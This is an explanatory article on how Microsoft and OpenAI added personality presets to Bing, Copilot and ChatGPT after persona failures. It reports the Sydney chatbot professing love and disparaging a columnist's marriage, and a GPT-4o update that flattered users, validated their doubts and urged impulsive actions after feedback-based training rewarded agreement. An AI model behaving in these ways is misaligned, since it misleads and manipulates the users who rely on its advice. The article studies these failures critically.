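# User-selectable personality presets as a response to AI persona failures

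## Fixed personas, selectable presets and the failures that came first

A personality preset is a ready-made tone or character that an AI assistant's developer writes and the user picks from a menu. The presets in OpenAI's ChatGPT include Friendly, Efficient and Cynical. Microsoft added a choice of tones to its Bing chatbot in 2023, and OpenAI turned to presets for ChatGPT in 2025. Each company had started with one personality for all users and added the options after that personality failed in public. The change raises the questions of whether presets make an assistant's behaviour more stable and reliable, and whether they shift responsibility for its failures onto the users who choose them. Presets could shift responsibility even if they don't make the assistant more reliable.

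### Where a persona comes from

An assistant's persona is the consistent character, tone and manner it shows in conversation. The default persona is the one a user gets without changing any setting.

The large language models behind AI assistants have no single persona at first. Developers first train them to predict the next piece of text across a vast collection of documents, and good predictions require some model of how very different people and fictional characters talk. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at the AI company Anthropic, compare a model at this stage to an author with many characters to draw on. Post-training, the next stage, brings out and refines one of those characters, the helpful Assistant. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this picture is, but they find it useful for predicting what assistants do.

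OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model on ideal answers written by people or existing models. The model then produces answers, which OpenAI scores on measures such as correctness, safety and whether users like them, and training makes the higher-rated kinds of answer more likely. The choice and weighting of these reward signals shape the model's character. Some developers now aim part of this training directly at traits and manner. RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* (2026) describes the aim as a stable base persona underneath every conversation, and notes that the public literature had barely explored the methods by mid-2026.

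The second source of a persona is the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message and the user usually never sees. Microsoft called Bing's version the metaprompt. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) gives "communicate in the user's language of choice" as a sample line, and says the model received the metaprompt along with the user's message, the recent conversation and the top search results. A system prompt is much quicker to change than a trained model, but it is also cruder. Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior at OpenAI, considered it too blunt a tool for something as delicate as disagreeing gracefully, according to VentureBeat (2025).

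*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) concludes that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its persona. The researchers had three openly available models play 275 different roles and recorded their activations, the internal numbers from which a model computes its next word. The roles differed most along a single line, with bards and ghosts towards one end and evaluators and consultants towards the other. The ordinary Assistant sat almost at the consultants' end. When the researchers pushed the activations away from that end, the models dropped the Assistant identity more readily, and one of them, Qwen 3 32B, began to invent a birthplace and years of work experience for itself. The researchers did not test ChatGPT or Bing, so the result supports a general expectation about such systems but no particular figure for either product.

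### Presets and the neighbouring controls

OpenAI describes a ChatGPT personality as the style and tone of its replies. Its help page lists Default, Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical, with sample answers for each. In one sample, a user whose message has gone unanswered for an hour asks whether they are overthinking it. The Efficient reply begins "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly one begins "Probably", and adds that this is no moral failing. The selected personality applies to every chat, including existing ones. OpenAI states that a personality does not change what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows, and that it should not affect things like code or a draft email. These statements describe what the company intends, and whether a change of tone leaves the substance unchanged needs testing.

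Three other controls sit close to presets, and the differences matter later on:

- A characteristic setting adjusts one trait. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* covers warmth, enthusiasm, emoji, and headers and lists, each of which the user can set to More, Default or Less. OpenAI announced these controls in December 2025, as Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025) reported, and they work on top of the chosen preset.
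- Custom instructions are free text in which the user tells the assistant how to behave in every chat. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans and 5,000 on the others.
- A choice of model replaces the trained system itself, so that abilities can change along with manner.

Users write their own custom instructions, but the developer writes a preset and shows users only its name and a short description, so they have much less say in the result. OpenAI warns that a saved memory asking for serious, professional answers may override or weaken a preset's visible traits, and that instructions given during a chat can do the same. Knowing which preset a user selected is therefore not enough to explain a given reply.

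### Sydney and the flattering update

In February 2023, Microsoft opened the new Bing, a search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, to a group of testers. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney, its code name during development. *‘I want to be alive 😈’* (Pringle, 2023) recounts the best-known case, a two-hour conversation with the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose. Roose asked about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for a person's repressed, hidden side. The chatbot said it wanted to be free and alive. Later it declared its love for Roose and insisted that his marriage was unhappy. When Roose tried to change the subject to buying a rake, the chatbot gave him a sensible list of things to consider, then declared its love again (GBH, 2023).

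Other testers had strange conversations too. Yusuf Mehdi, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, said there were a handful of known cases among about a million tester previews. That may well be right, though it counts only the conversations that came to light. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* traced the trouble to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and to the model's tendency to reflect the user's tone. Microsoft soon capped chats at five exchanges per session and 50 per day, as announced in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. It also gave testers a choice of three chat tones.

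The failure at OpenAI looked different. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the assistant began to praise almost anything. VentureBeat described a widely shared Reddit post in which a user had proposed selling excrement on a stick as a gag gift. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

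The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each reply, and people sometimes reward an answer for agreeing with them. OpenAI believes that this signal, together with other changes, weakened the main one that had been limiting sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice). The company's pre-release checks included no test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because the small number of users who had tried it seemed to like it. The resulting model departed from the persona OpenAI had set out in its own specification, which has a whole section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out to Fortune (2025).

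In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI observed that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week and that "a single default can't capture every preference", and it promised a choice of default personalities. This is a fair point about differences in taste, but the April update failed because it gave unearned praise, which is a problem whatever tone a user prefers.

### Three kinds of instability, and sycophancy

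Sydney is a case of drift, a change of persona during one conversation. Microsoft later used the term "conversational drift". Drift also occurs in other models. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

To study what triggers drift, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each kind of topic, and tracked how far the replies moved from the Assistant end of their line. Coding and writing help kept the models close to the default persona. Conversations that resembled therapy, and philosophical ones about the nature of AI, drew all three models away from it. The user's latest message accounted for between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the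 line, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. The subject of a conversation therefore seems to matter a great deal, and Microsoft's first remedy, a cap on conversation length, deals with it only indirectly.

A version shift is a change of persona that happens when the developer replaces or updates the model. In April 2025, the assistant's persona changed overnight for people who hadn't changed any settings. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, so shifts of some size were routine.

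The third kind, leakage, is behaviour trained for one preset that appears when the user has not selected it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces a surge in goblin metaphors partly to the training of a preset called Nerdy. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that the metaphors then spread to other modes. An assistant without presets cannot have this fault, so any gain in stability from presets has to be weighed against it.

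Sycophancy does not belong on this list, because an assistant that praised every business plan, in every chat and version, would be stable and still do harm. The GPT-4o flattery arrived through a version shift, which is partly why people noticed it so fast. If ChatGPT had flattered users from the start, there would have been no earlier behaviour to compare it with and no better version to restore.

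Not every departure from the default is harmful. Lu and colleagues asked one model harmful questions just after it had played a role. The further the role was from the Assistant, the more often the model gave a harmful answer, but the correlation was only moderate (between 0.39 and 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing the demon. Presets therefore need testing for the quality of their advice as well as for stability, which measures only how much a persona moves.

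### What would answer the two questions

The most direct way to test whether a preset reduces the fault would be to run the same model on the same prompts with and without the preset, and score the replies for accuracy and for agreement with the user's mistakes. Testers would also need long conversations that include emotional subjects to catch drift, repeat tests after each update to catch version shift, and replies given under the other settings to catch leakage.

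User approval is weak evidence, since the users who tried the flattering update before its launch liked it. A fall in complaints after a company adds a menu of presets is not much better. Microsoft added its chat tones and capped the length of chats during the same preview, so either change could explain any later drop in complaints.

The second question, whether a preset shifts responsibility, depends on what responsibility means. A person is causally responsible for an outcome if their act helped bring it about and the outcome would have been different without it. They are answerable for it if others can fairly ask them to explain it, take blame for it and put it right, which depends on what they knew and how much they could control. Legal liability is narrower and means that a court or regulator can make someone pay or change what they do.

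In both episodes, users helped cause the failure but were not answerable for it. Thumbs-up clicks contributed to GPT-4o's flattery, but nobody who clicked was choosing a flattering model for 500 million people. OpenAI wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility" to interpret that feedback correctly, which accepts answerability but leaves liability open. Microsoft wrote that Bing could be "prompted/provoked" into replies outside its intended tone. This is accurate about the cause, because Roose did steer the conversation towards dark subjects. It does not make him answerable for the replies, because Microsoft had released the chatbot without expecting conversations of that length, as Mehdi acknowledged.

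With a preset, the user also makes a selection, and each sense of responsibility requires different evidence about that choice. The main evidence about causation comes from comparing the preset with the default. If the same flattery appears under every option, the user's choice did not cause it. Answerability depends on what people could read in the menu, whether they could have foreseen the result, and whether the developer had tested the option and could correct it. Somebody who picks Friendly after reading that personalities leave the safety rules unchanged has little reason to expect worse advice. Any blame the user bears need not reduce the developer's, since two parties can both be fully answerable for the same harm.

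In 2023, Microsoft advised users to be cautious with Bing's summaries and "use their best judgement". How far such a warning protects a company from liability is a legal question, and the evidence on it is in statutes, contracts and court rulings.

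## Bing's three conversation styles and Copilot's later settings

Microsoft first raised the idea of a style control in mid-February 2023, when it reviewed the new Bing's first week. To improve search answers, it was considering a toggle between precision and creativity, and it planned to quadruple the source material that the model received for questions about hard figures. It discussed long chats that went astray separately, saying it was looking at ways to give users "more fine-tuned control". Two weeks later, Microsoft released a single menu of three styles that addressed both problems. The styles are hard to judge because accuracy and manner changed together.

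### How Creative, Balanced and Precise arrived

Microsoft announced the styles on 21 February in *The new Bing and Edge*, a post in which it also began to relax its new limits on conversation length. Precise would give shorter answers focused on search, Creative would give longer, chattier ones, and Balanced would fall in between. Microsoft said it wanted to give users more control over the chatbot's behaviour to suit their needs. The post also discussed the long sessions behind the strange chats, but Microsoft had responded to those by capping conversation length, and it did not present the styles as a remedy.

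Mikhail Parakhin, the executive who ran Bing, gave a more revealing reason on Twitter in the same weeks. He wrote that the team could make Bing very creative or keep it closely tied to its sources, but that it was "super-hard to get both". When someone suggested letting users set the temperature, a number that controls how random each word choice is, Parakhin replied that the team was adding a similar control, though not exactly temperature. By this account, Microsoft offered the menu because it had not solved an engineering trade-off, and it left the choice to users. That is a reasonable design if people understand what they give up with each option.

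Some testers had the selector in the last days of February. A late bug delayed the release, and on 28 February Parakhin said the team had decided on a final version. The selector was live by 1 March, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing AI Chat Response Tones* (2023). Parakhin wrote that about 90% of users should have it, and that the other 10%, a control group, would start to see it that day. In its announcement, Microsoft called the options Chat Tones and repeated that users should decide which behaviour suited them. The company soon settled on the name "conversation styles".

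### What changed under each style

The Bing screen described each style in one line. Search Engine Roundtable's *How Bing Thinks About The Bing Chat Modes* (2023) recorded those lines and Parakhin's advice on when to use each style. Parakhin later disclosed which models ran the styles, according to The Decoder's *Bing Chat offers 100% GPT-4 in creative and precision modes* (2023). He also later disclosed roughly how many people used them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Chat / Microsoft Copilot Mode Usage* (2023).

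| | Creative | Balanced (default) | Precise |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-screen description, March 2023 | "original and imaginative, creating surprise and entertainment for you" | "reasonable and coherent, balancing accuracy and creativity in conversation" | "factual and concise, prioritizing accuracy and relevancy for you" |
| Parakhin's advice, March 2023 | For new content; longer, more expressive, slower | For common tasks such as search; fastest | Most factual, with the least conjecture |
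| Models, August 2023 | GPT-4 only | A mixture that included GPT-4 | GPT-4 only |
| Share of users, November 2023 | About 15% | Perhaps 60–70% | About 15% |

When a Twitter user asked what the switch between styles did, Parakhin answered that there were "multiple changes", including different prompts and models with different fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and different training on human feedback. Creative also had a larger context, so it could take in more text at once. These remarks are short and informal, but they come from the person in charge of the product.

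Outsiders have inferred the rest. Some thought the styles were mostly temperature settings, though Parakhin's replies are evidence against this. Others guessed that Creative ran on a larger model, or that the system prompt accounted for most of the differences. Microsoft Press' *Writing effective prompts for Copilot* mentions a low temperature and the Precise option in the same sentence but doesn't explain whether one sets the other. It is also unclear whether Bing searched the web differently under each style. Microsoft called Precise more search-focused, which could mean that it ran more searches, kept closer to what it found, or only gave answers that read more like search results.

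The Bing styles therefore combined a preset with a choice of model. Someone who switched from Balanced to Precise in August 2023 moved from a mixture of models to GPT-4 alone. Any improvement in the answers may have come entirely from the stronger model rather than the factual tone.

A style could also change after a user had chosen it. TechRadar's *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing gets a personality makeover you may not like* (2023) reported that on 13 March 2023 Microsoft's Yusuf Mehdi announced a test that made Balanced replies shorter and quicker but didn't change the other two styles. People in the test who had never opened the menu could find Bing terser from one day to the next. This was a small version shift inside a preset that kept its name. It also affected the style with the most users, but Balanced was the default, so its popularity is weak evidence of how many people preferred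 it.

### The length limits and the attribution problem

The Sydney conversations faded from the news in the weeks when the styles came in, but a cap on chat length makes it hard to credit the styles. Microsoft limited chats to five exchanges, or turns, on 17 February and raised the limit to six on 21 February. It was still six when the styles launched. The trouble had come from 15-question sessions, so in early March nobody could have that kind of conversation in any style. Calm behaviour at that point is no evidence that any of the three styles would have held up in a long chat.

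Microsoft made other changes in the same days. On 24 February Parakhin announced v96, a new version of Bing's system prompt that altered the tone of voice and relaxed some constraints. The update that prepared for it also added what the team called tagging, which marks each piece of text the model receives as an instruction, a search result, the user's words or the model's own. Without those marks, the model sometimes lost track of who had said what after a conversation had run for several turns. Parakhin explained elsewhere on Twitter that a model in this state continues the pattern in front of it, so an argument tends to produce more argument. Tagging therefore addressed quarrelsome replies directly, and was a more plausible fix for them than a menu of styles. The announcement of the styles also separately listed an improvement to behaviours that had made replies seem "defensive or adversarial".

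Coverage at the time did not always separate these changes. Gizmodo's *‘Dance, Bing, Dance’* presented the selector as part of v96 and described Creative as an attempt to restore some of Bing's opinionated flair under strong restrictions. If a user found Bing livelier and less hostile that week, there were at least five possible causes: the cap, the prompt, the tagging, the repair to defensive replies and the style itself.

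Later increases in the cap offer a slightly better test. Microsoft raised it to eight turns around 4 March, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023), and to 15 on 13 March. By 1 June it stood at 30, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023), twice the length at which Microsoft had first seen trouble. If Bing stayed in character through those longer chats, the cap cannot fully explain its better behaviour. The styles may have helped, but so may tagging and further training, which addressed the fault more directly.

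The lack of another famous conversation might mean that the problem had gone, or that journalists had stopped looking for it. Very long chats were also rare from the start. Microsoft reported in February that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, so a fault that appears mainly in such chats could persist without showing up in general measures of satisfaction.

Microsoft could in principle have isolated the menu's effect by comparing how often replies turned hostile for users with the selector and for the control group without it, provided both groups had the same prompt, tagging and turn limit. The announcement of the styles includes no such comparison, and the turn limit would have restricted it to short chats.

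Microsoft's own account of how it tried to make the new Bing responsible does not mention the three styles. Microsoft published it in April 2023, a month after the styles launched. The measures include a phased release, required sign-in, answers based on search results, automatic filters for harmful content, instructions in the system prompt and notices that the user is talking to an AI. A separate entry on conversational drift gives the limit on turns as the remedy. Microsoft (2024) updated the list the following February and added several measures, such as letting the model fill out an ambiguous request. The update kept the turn limits and still did not mention the styles, which had been in the product for almost a year.

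The omission does not prove that the styles had no steadying effect, but it does suggest that the people responsible for safety at Microsoft did not count on one. In a design toolkit, Microsoft used the style selector to illustrate the guideline "Provide global controls". This fits the reason the company gave at launch, which was to let people have the kind of answer they wanted. The timing alone is not enough evidence that Microsoft used presets to fix Sydney.

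### How the styles disappeared

Microsoft renamed Bing's chatbot Copilot in November 2023 and withdrew the styles in stages during 2024. In March, Microsoft (2024) told administrators of its business version that the style selector would move from the main screen to a settings menu, a change it expected to finish by early May. The same update added a warning at the bottom of each chat that AI-generated content may be incorrect.

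The support thread *Why does Copilot's conversation style option leave only "more Balanced"?* (2024) shows that by 19 May some users could find only Balanced. At least one person got the other two styles back by resetting the Edge browser, but lost them again within days. In July, mornem (2024) asked in *Copilot chat "Styles" missing* whether the feature now required payment. A reply in Microsoft's voice said the company was removing the need to select a tone to make Copilot simpler and more intuitive, and that users could ask for a tone in their message.

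In another thread, *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*, a user passed on a different explanation from Microsoft support. Support said Microsoft had removed the selector to limit the "cognitive overhead of model selection", and Copilot would now choose the right model for the conversation. This account is second-hand, but it agrees with what Parakhin had disclosed about the models behind the styles.

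If a style is only a tone, asking for it in the message may well work as well as a selector, but if it is also a choice of model, asking for precision may produce precise-sounding prose from a system that is no better at the task. The same user believed that naming a style in the message worked just as well as the old selector. Another, who had the paid version, complained of getting only creative answers. The user who started the thread relied on Precise for mathematics and programming, and reported errors or wrong answers without it. In October, angelinafrost28 (2024), who also wanted Precise for mathematics, reported in *No styles for new copilot* that a redesigned Copilot had no styles.

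The forum posts show that a preset can provide only limited stability, because users who had found a setting that worked for them could not keep it. Several learned of the change only when the option vanished from their screens. The posts are too few to show how many people minded, and none of these users ran a controlled comparison.

### Real Talk and Mico

Microsoft brought personality back to Copilot on 23 October 2025, in a release it presented as a step towards an AI companion. The release included Mico, an optional animated character that changed colour and expression during voice conversations, and Real Talk, a conversation style that would challenge the user's assumptions "with care" and adapt to the user's "vibe". At first both were limited to the United States, and Real Talk also required users to sign in and be at least 18.

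Windows Latest's *Microsoft rolls out Real Talk for Copilot worldwide* (2026) reported that Real Talk reached the rest of the world in January 2026, along with two further settings, one for the depth of the answer and one for writing style. The article said this was not a comeback for Sydney. Real Talk drew on what Copilot remembered about the user and let the user see its reasoning. Windows Report's *Copilot Real Talk Goes Global as Microsoft Pushes More Human-Like AI* added that it might offer other viewpoints or steer the conversation, where ordinary Copilot would only answer. Like the Bing styles, Real Talk therefore changed more than the tone.

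Microsoft closed the Real Talk mode about six weeks later, in early March, and archived the existing conversations. The company said Real Talk had always been an experiment, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026). In the October announcement, Microsoft had introduced it as one of the release's features for making Copilot more personal and had not called it an experiment.

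Microsoft next retired Mico as a core feature when it merged its Copilot apps in August 2026, Bishop (2026) reported in *Farewell, Mico*. The change reached accounts gradually from 18 August. According to Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* (2026), people can still talk to Copilot aloud, but Mico now appears only in Learn Live, a tutoring feature. Microsoft says it is using what it learned from Mico about warmth and expressiveness in Copilot. Users cannot carry over their customised versions of Mico, The Next Web noted in *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it*. The outlet placed Mico in a long line of discarded Microsoft characters that began in 1995 with Bob, a cartoon house with a dog as a guide.

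By late 2026, neither personality option from the 2025 release remained in ordinary Copilot conversations. In July 2026, the menu in the business version offered Auto, Quick Response and Think Deeper, according to Collab365's *Copilot Chat model picker swaps GPT names* (2026), although named models soon reappeared for some users. The three options set how much time the system spends on an answer. They keep the choice between speed and care that had separated Balanced from Precise, but no longer describe it in terms of personality.

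### Choosing accuracy and choosing attitude

Unlike the Real Talk preset, Precise promised more factual answers. A tester can check this by asking questions with known answers under each style and counting the errors. Parakhin recommended Balanced for its speed but called Precise the most factual. If that is true, most users were getting a less factual style by default unless they changed it. Microsoft may have had good reasons to make that trade-off for them, since a fast answer is often good enough for a simple search.

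Creative suited jobs such as drafting social media posts, for which Microsoft's *Prompts for communicators using the new AI-powered Bing* recommended it. It was risky when someone left it on and asked a factual question. Microsoft Press warned its readers that Creative was more likely to make things up, but the on-screen label promised surprise and entertainment, with no mention of invented facts. A user who had seen only the screen had no reason to expect more errors, so choosing Creative is a weak reason to blame them.

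The attitude promised for Real Talk is harder to test. Pushing back is a nuisance when the user is right, so a fair test needs cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong. When a Windows Latest writer asked Real Talk for its opinion of AI in Windows, the response was critical of Microsoft. This could have been candour, but Copilot had information about the writer's interest in Windows and could have fitted its answer to what a seasoned Windows user was likely to think, which would be closer to sycophancy. The promise to adapt to the user's vibe makes the second reading hard to dismiss, particularly because Bing often reflected the user's tone in 2023.

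An attitude that users must select also reaches only those who want it. People who come to an assistant for reassurance seem unlikely to turn on a mode that argues with them, though they may need it most. But Microsoft described Copilot in every style as "empathetic and supportive, not sycophantic". If that was true of the default, Real Talk was mainly a matter of taste and removing it did little harm.

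At least one user disagreed. In *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot*, Round Cat Rawlins (2026) wrote that Real Talk had admitted gaps in its knowledge, suggested where to check and pointed out flaws in reasoning, and that ordinary Copilot could not replace it. This is one person's impression of a favourite feature. But admitting uncertainty is part of being accurate, and if Rawlins was right, Microsoft tied it to an optional personality and then withdrew both.

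## ChatGPT's path from the 2025 rollback to a menu of personalities

OpenAI came closer to presenting personality presets as a fix for a persona failure than Microsoft, which never presented its conversation styles as a cure for Sydney. When OpenAI explained at the end of April 2025 why it had withdrawn the flattering version of GPT-4o, it said users would be able to "choose from multiple default personalities". The first four arrived in August, and OpenAI revised the menu several times over the following year. It also kept changing the underlying model, and the menu's history can't be understood without those changes.

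### What OpenAI promised after the rollback

The post makes the promise twice, with different implications. Near the top, OpenAI wrote that it was testing fixes, then said it was changing how it used feedback, to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and adding personalization features. On its own, this passage implies that user choice was part of the repair.

Further down, OpenAI listed four steps to "realign the model's behavior". It would adjust its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, add safeguards for honesty, let more users test models before release, and expand its own tests. None of these steps involved a menu. The company turned to user control after the list, on the separate grounds that people should be able to adjust ChatGPT, where this was safe and feasible, "if they don't agree with the default behavior".

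In April, someone who disliked the flattery could have changed a setting, but someone who believed it would have seen nothing to change.

In a longer account published on 2 May, OpenAI said that personality problems could now block a launch even when user trials looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned an optional early testing phase for interested users. It also promised to announce even subtle updates, having said little about this one. Willison (2025), who had called the first post "relatively thin", welcomed the second and compared it to a good outage postmortem, with a "personality bug" in place of the outage. Throughout the second post, OpenAI treats the flattery as a fault for the developer to find and fix, and it does not mention presets.

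OpenAI had also begun to experiment with optional personalities before the flattering update, though the update may have hastened the presets. The *ChatGPT release notes* record a new custom instructions form in January 2025 that asked users what traits they wanted ChatGPT to have. On 1 April the company launched Monday, an irreverent personality for text and voice, as a one-month surprise. It withdrew Monday on 1 May and said it was already working on new personalities.

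The releases that followed changed both the model and the options:

| Period | Model and release process | Users' options |
|---|---|---|
| April–May 2025 | Return to the earlier GPT-4o; new sycophancy tests | Promise of several personalities |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, with training against over-agreement; then a warmer default | Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd; return of GPT-4o for paying users |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1, with a warmer default | Eight options, including the default |
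| December 2025 | GPT-5.2, with the same warmer tone | Four characteristic settings |
| January–June 2026 | Repeated changes to the default's tone | End of GPT-4o and of Nerdy |

### Four presets with GPT-5

GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025, and the first presets came with it. Cynic was sarcastic, Robot precise and emotionless, Listener warm and laid-back, and Nerd playful and keen to explain. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) called them a research preview that users had to switch on and that worked only in text. The company said they were possible because GPT-5 was more steerable, or better at adopting a manner on request.

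The same announcement describes the work on sycophancy in a different section. OpenAI collected examples that would normally lead a model to agree too readily, and trained GPT-5 not to. On prompts designed to draw out sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. The presets appear later, under the heading "More ways to customize ChatGPT", where OpenAI connects them to sycophancy in one sentence, saying that all four "meet or exceed our bar on internal evals for reducing sycophancy".

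This was a useful assurance that the new tones would not undo the fix, but it is hard to assess because OpenAI did not state the passing threshold or give a score for each preset. One of the four could have flattered users more than the default and still passed. The missing score matters most for Listener, because a warm manner seems closest to the flattery OpenAI had just corrected.

*GPT-5 debuts with new ChatGPT personalities to curb sycophancy* (Çıtak, 2025) went further than OpenAI by presenting the presets as a way to reduce excessive agreement. Fortune (2025) described them as a way to make the chatbot feel more natural and better suited to the context, which is closer to OpenAI's own description. A tester whose article appeared in Business News Orange County (2025) enjoyed Cynic's sarcasm and found Robot the most helpful, but thought none of the four was revolutionary because a quick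 prompt could already change ChatGPT's tone. That is true, but a menu also reaches people who would not think to write such a prompt.

### The complaints about a cold GPT-5

Many users disliked the new default, and OpenAI's release notes say the company heard that GPT-5 seemed "too reserved and professional". By 12 August, OpenAI had restored GPT-4o to the model list for all paying users. Three days later, it made GPT-5's default personality warmer. According to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1 Model With New Personalization Options*, OpenAI had acknowledged that many people preferred GPT-4o's responses. ARY News' *OpenAI adds warmth and emoji sliders to ChatGPT personalization* (2025) later described the year as a swing from a model that was too sycophantic to one that felt cold.

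ChatGPT already offered a warm preset, Listener, when these complaints came in, so users who found GPT-5 cold could have chosen it. Perhaps many never opened the settings, or perhaps they missed something in GPT-4o that a change of tone could not supply. OpenAI offered paying users a different model and changed the default for everyone rather than relying on the preset, so it still had to get the default right even with a menu of personalities.

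The August change also raised the question of how warmth differs from flattery. OpenAI described warmth as small acknowledgements such as "Good question" or "Great start", and defined sycophancy as "excessive flattery that can feel insincere". In May it had described the problem more broadly, saying that the April model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. An assistant can do all of those without complimenting the user. ChatGPT would also repeat the April fault on a small scale if it said "Great start" about a hopeless draft rather than a promising one.

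OpenAI reported that the warmer default was no more sycophantic than the first version of GPT-5 on the same internal tests. It also admitted that teaching a model to be warm without being sycophantic was still a research problem. These statements were more informative than its note of 25 April, which described the flattering update as "subtle changes" that made GPT-4o better at guiding conversations towards productive outcomes.

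### Eight options with GPT-5.1

Until 7 November 2025, changing ChatGPT's personality preset affected only new conversations. OpenAI then made the change apply immediately to existing conversations too, which it said would keep the experience consistent. Five days later, it released GPT-5.1 and added more presets to the menu.

OpenAI renamed Listener to Friendly, Robot to Efficient, Cynic to Cynical and Nerd to Nerdy. It also added Professional, Candid and Quirky, which made eight options including the default. The new names describe a manner of speaking, whereas most of the old ones suggested characters. The descriptions changed less. OpenAI described Listener as "warm and laid-back" in August 2025 and Friendly as "warm and chatty" by June 2026, and in both cases promised that it would reflect the user's thoughts back "with calm clarity and light wit".

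SD Times reported that OpenAI was updating the Default, Friendly and Efficient presets but leaving Cynical and Nerdy unchanged. People who had chosen Listener therefore got a revised preset with a new name, running on a new model. Cynical and Nerdy also moved to GPT-5.1, so their users may have noticed a difference too.

Candid is the new option most closely connected to the April failure. OpenAI says it gives honest feedback and recommends it for plans and decisions "where sugarcoating would get in the way". The flattering GPT-4o had failed to give honest feedback on plans. OpenAI says Friendly will also point out trade-offs and likely outcomes, but a user who reads the menu quickly could easily conclude that the options other than Candid sugarcoat.

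The default became warmer again in the same release. OpenAI said GPT-5.1 Instant, the version most people used, was more conversational and often surprised testers with its playfulness. In *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.1, Along With Renamed and New Personalities* (2025), John Gruber of the technology blog Daring Fireball dismissed the warmth as phony and likened its appeal for some people to that of an addictive drug. He nevertheless called the personality setting the best feature OpenAI had added to ChatGPT that year.

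The two judgements are consistent, and together they make a good case for presets. A company with hundreds of millions of users will tend to tune its default to popular taste, and a menu lets users with other tastes choose a different personality if they look for one.

### Simo's case for choice

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications, made the company's fullest argument for presets in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*, an essay that accompanied GPT-5.1. She wrote that some of ChatGPT's more than 800 million users want direct, neutral answers and others want empathy and conversation, so "one default clearly can't meet everyone's needs". In her account, presets are for the many people who prefer simple, guided control, and custom instructions are for those who want more detailed control. Simo conceded that eight personalities cannot cover the full range of human diversity.

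The essay also reports OpenAI user research that fits less well with a menu of personalities. According to this research, most people "don't want different personas or split personalities". They want a single assistant that adapts its tone to the conversation, with more empathy about health or relationships and more directness for search and copywriting.

The finding is about how one person's conversations differ from each other. A menu of presets lets different people choose different personalities, but a preset that applies to every chat cannot adjust to those differences by itself. Somebody who picks Efficient for work still has it selected when they ask about a family illness. The model may soften its tone, or the user may remember to change the setting.

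OpenAI probably intends a preset to be only a starting point from which the model adapts, which is a coherent defense of presets. But the result then depends mostly on how well the model reads the situation, and better reading would improve the default just as much. As Simo reports it, the research supports a more adaptable default at least as strongly as it supports a menu. The essay gives no figures or methods, so it is unclear how large a majority "most people" means.

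Simo admitted that custom instructions had not always worked and that a user-defined personality sometimes drifted during a conversation. In the essay, Simo wrote that custom instructions would hold across multiple turns with GPT-5.1, but did not promise the same for presets.

Simo then warned against giving people whatever they ask for, because personalization that only reinforced their worldview would not help them. Simo gave the example of being able to edit a husband's traits, and said that making him always agree would be tempting but clearly a bad idea. An AI, Simo argued, should both adapt to us and challenge us, as the best people in our lives do. Simo said that where to draw the line was one of the central questions in OpenAI's debates about customization, but did not say where the company had drawn it.

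The warning applies less to presets than to custom instructions. A user can write an instruction that asks ChatGPT to agree with everything, but OpenAI writes the presets, can test each one before release, and has not offered one whose stated purpose is agreement. Choosing from a tested list is one of the safer ways to personalize an assistant.

Presets give the user only limited authority over how ChatGPT sounds. Simo wrote that millions of different versions of ChatGPT would be "far better than us deciding" how one version should sound for everyone, but with presets the user still chooses from versions that OpenAI designed.

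Two readers' comments under the essay show how hard it is to decide how far a model should defer to its users. One, who thought of ChatGPT as something like a friend, hoped OpenAI would favour adult autonomy over paternalism. The other wanted "consistency in my tools, pushback in humans", and complained that pushback from a model could get in the way of finishing a task. Neither asked ChatGPT to challenge them more. They may know their own needs well, but a company that followed such requests without limit would end up with a model like the agreeable husband.

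### Warmth controls and the menu in late 2026

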